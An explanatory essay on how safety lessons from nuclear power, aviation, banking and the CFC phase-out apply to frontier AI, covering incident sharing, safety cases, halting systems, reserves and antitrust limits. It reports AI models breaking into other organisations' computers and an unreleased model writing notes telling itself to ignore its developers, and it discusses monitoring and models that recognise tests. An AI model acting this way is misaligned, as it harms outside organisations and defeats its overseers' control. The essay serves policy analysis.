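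The nuclear lesson applies in full, and attackers make it more important because they search for a weakness that several safeguards share. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't trust a very low estimate of the chance that all its safeguards will fail together.

### Share incident reports and inspect peers

Operators at Three Mile Island might have avoided a meltdown if the warning from Davis-Besse had reached them. AI companies also have problems in common. In 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers.

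In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. Outsiders waited about 11 months to hear of that one, compared with the 13 months that the warning from Davis-Besse went unheeded. In one of the six, according to Fried and Sabin, an unreleased model wrote summaries for its own later use that included instructions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. It now promises to report straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases can take longer, and OpenAI decides which cases are complex.

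A company learns from such reports regardless of what its competitors do, so this half of the lesson applies now. The main risk is that details of a break-in also help attackers. That is a reason to delay publishing some of them, but not to avoid sharing them privately with other developers.

Peer inspection in the nuclear industry depended on conditions that AI companies mostly lack. American utilities in 1979 generally served separate regions, so visiting inspectors did not work for competitors who could use what they saw. A strong regulator and insurer also backed the inspections. The oil industry tried to copy the arrangement after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010. A presidential commission recommended a safety institute modelled on INPO and independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group. The industry instead set up its Center for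 Offshore Safety inside the lobby group.

Outside inspectors suit AI better than peer reviewers do. The blog post *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) describes a promise by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to give outside reviewers a desk, an access badge and a laptop inside the company. The NRC similarly keeps its own inspectors at every American nuclear plant. But a company that invites reviewers can also ask them to leave, while the NRC's inspectors don't need an invitation.

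### Require evidence before release

In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan compared AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those four industries, governments usually decide how much risk is acceptable by weighing the benefits against the harm. Companies must then show that their products are safe enough, and inspectors return to check. Özcan found that AI companies mostly govern themselves, and that their warning signs and responses to them are loosely defined. The EU can now enforce some duties, but AI companies still write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

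A drug trial is informative because patients later take the drug that was tested. But an AI developer may change a model a month after testing it, and customers may connect it to tools that the testers never tried. Harm can also begin before release, as it did at Hugging Face. Developers therefore need to produce evidence earlier than drug companies do, and to produce new evidence for each model.

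OpenAI has accepted the first part of this. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, each would be a "safety case", an organised argument, with evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will not harm anyone outside the company. Supporting claims might be that it can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice if it tried, and that staff could stop it in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a critic can see where the argument is weak.

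OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides its safeguards into stages: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. This improves on a single check before release, since a company may use a model internally for months before selling it.

Preparing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people, although the Nimrod fleet had a safety case. In his 2009 official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Kierans and colleagues cite similar research on Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima, which described the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts while the industry formally complied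 with requirements.

AI also lacks the evidence that aviation gets from DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, under which engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the test that checks it. A trained model has no lines of code that fulfil a requirement such as "do not deceive the user". OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that new abilities at each level make it hard to bring them up to the standard of aviation or nuclear power.

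The lesson of testing before each stage applies only partly to advanced AI. Such tests can catch known dangers, and a developer that can't explain why a training run is safe should not continue it. But passing them is much weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for a pump, and it is weakest for rare failures and for models that recognise tests.

### Hold reserves and keep the ability to stop

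Capital protects a bank against losses from almost any cause. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI has no equivalent, for three reasons. First, a bank's losses are all in money, but an AI agent might expose medical records, pay the wrong person and break a law, and these harms have no common unit. Second, a dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss from any source, whereas extra human reviewers can't restore a deleted database and a backup can't recall an email. Third, a bank can replace lost money later, but nobody can make leaked records private again.

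The last reason is the strongest. In their model, the share of harm that operators undo is

ψ = P(they detect it in time) × P(they can reverse it, once detected)

For irreversible harm, the second probability is zero, so ψ is zero no matter how good the detection is. This assumes that review comes too late to stop the action. A monitor that blocks a payment before it leaves the bank counts as prevention and can work.

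Nagaraj and Lee are right about capital in the strict sense, but other reserves still help. American nuclear operators must carry insurance, and after a serious accident all of them must contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the operators' liability at that amount. Kierans and colleagues recommend similar caps for AI developers that get their safety practices certified. A shared fund would compensate some victims quickly and give each company a reason to watch the others. But the estimated cost of Fukushima is roughly ten times as large, and a cap leaves the public to pay the rest. For organisations that use AI, the most useful reserve is spare capacity, such as staff who can still do the work themselves or a contract guaranteeing space on another provider's computers.

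The ability to stop is easier to copy. In many reactors, electromagnets hold up the control rods, so the rods drop into the core if the power fails. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output likewise stops if the system goes down.

AI systems act faster than people can decide how to respond. In August 2026 OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flagged something worrying. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. That is far quicker than OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face, but fast agents can do a lot of damage in an hour. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a company under pressure has a reason to cut the monitoring.

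Companies have also stopped work on a larger scale. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a feature of company policies in 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. This is better evidence that a company will stop work than a written policy is, because OpenAI delayed training it wanted to do.

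Stopping a model is safe only if people can manage without it. Halting a research run delays the work and costs money. If a hospital has no other way to check prescriptions, halting the model could cause the harm that the halt was supposed to prevent. A developer also can't halt a copy that someone has stolen or downloaded. The lesson applies well inside a laboratory, but outside only where customers have kept another way to work.

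### Act early on harms that cannot be undone

Governments agreed to cut long-lived CFCs before the science was settled. Some harms from AI would also last, because nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them, or an engineered virus once it has spread. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works against such harm, for example by never giving an agent the power to take the dangerous action.

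Delaying advanced AI also has downsides. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still argues for slower progress so that safety work can keep up.

The value of a delay depends on what people learn during it. Suppose a model brings benefits worth 1 unit a month but has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm. If three months of tests would expose 70 per cent of dangerous models, waiting forgoes 3 units of benefit and prevents 7 units of harm on average. If two weeks of tests would expose only 4 per cent, waiting forgoes about 0.5 units of benefit and prevents 0.4 units of harm on average.

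The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Häggström (2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that AI needs six more generations to reach the most dangerous level, in which case six such waits would add only 84 days. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has also delayed a training run by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its weights.

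The argument for early action is at least as strong for AI as it was for CFCs. But the CFC phase-out worked because every large producer had to take part. If only one AI company holds back, the main effect may be that a competitor overtakes it.

| Lesson | What made it work elsewhere | Does AI meet the condition? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise the whole system | Supervisors could see the links | Not yet, but registers are feasible | Applies |
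| Make safeguards fail independently | Engineers could separate shared causes | Partly, since attackers and similar models add hidden ones | Applies |
| Share reports and inspect peers | Similar faults, and inspectors who were not rivals | Similar faults, but strong rivalry | Reports apply; outside inspectors suit AI better than peers |
| Require evidence before release | Tests resembled later use | Only partly | Applies in part, starting during training |
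| Hold reserves and be able to stop | Money could cover the loss; people had a safe fallback | For some harms and some uses | Capital doesn't transfer; halting applies where a fallback exists |
| Act early on irreversible harm | All the large producers took part | No | Sound, but needs joint action |

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, would object to parts of this list. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to take decades to transform the economy because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They oppose policies modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, which would limit who can build or obtain powerful models. They argue that such limits would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure by making everyone dependent on a few companies.

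Some researchers favour making society resilient, which means better able to absorb harm and recover from it. When a model is asked to write a persuasive email, the request often doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. The recipient's email provider and bank have more information, so their defences can work whichever model the fraudster used.

Recent incidents give this view some support. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented a lot of them. A researcher at OpenAI partly agreed, blaming both weak security and models that had improved faster than expected. Resilience also fits several lessons in the table, since spare capacity and incident reports help regardless of what causes the next failure.

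However, a society can learn from a failure only if it survives. Hospitals can prepare for an AI outage, but an engineered virus could kill millions before better defences were ready. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses also gives little protection against what happens inside a laboratory, where OpenAI's agents went from first contact to an attack on another company in about three days. Resilience is therefore the better guide when harm is frequent and repairable, and prevention is better when it is irreversible.

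Kapoor has also objected that nuclear weapons are a poor comparison because they involve central control and physical limits that AI lacks. Kierans and colleagues reply that they mean civilian nuclear power, where the danger is an accident and companies must plan for harm greater than they could ever pay for. That is a better comparison, although an AI model, unlike a power station, may not stay where its builders put it.

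### Shared limits and antitrust law

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman address the problem of waiting alone by proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), laboratories would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. But the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, whereas the Montreal Protocol had amounts and dates from the beginning.

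Altman and Brockman suggest tracking progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that came next. If those probabilities were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their geometric mean would be 1/4 and the perplexity would be 4. Better models have lower scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The EU's computing threshold is a similarly rough guide to capability.

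Competition law is a further obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between American competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to hold back better products could violate it. Arguing that the promise improves safety may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

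AI companies already face a claim of this kind. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The claim looks weak because similar opinions are not an agreement, but a signed deal on limits would be much easier to challenge in court. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

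The obstacle is much smaller for some lessons, such as exchanging incident reports, because they don't reduce what customers can buy the way an agreement to delay models does. Companies can also raise their own standards without an agreement, and the courts may push them to. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which an American court found a tugboat's owner at fault because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though few tugboats carried one. A court could similarly find an AI company negligent for lacking a cheap way to halt its models, even if its rivals lacked one too. The possibility of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to act before harm occurs, but victims can sue only afterward.

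Governments could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limits themselves, because companies that obey a law are not making a deal with one another. CFC producers stopped production under such rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for government measures to support monitoring and coordination between laboratories, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for legislation. In the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, binding limits would probably require an act of Congress.
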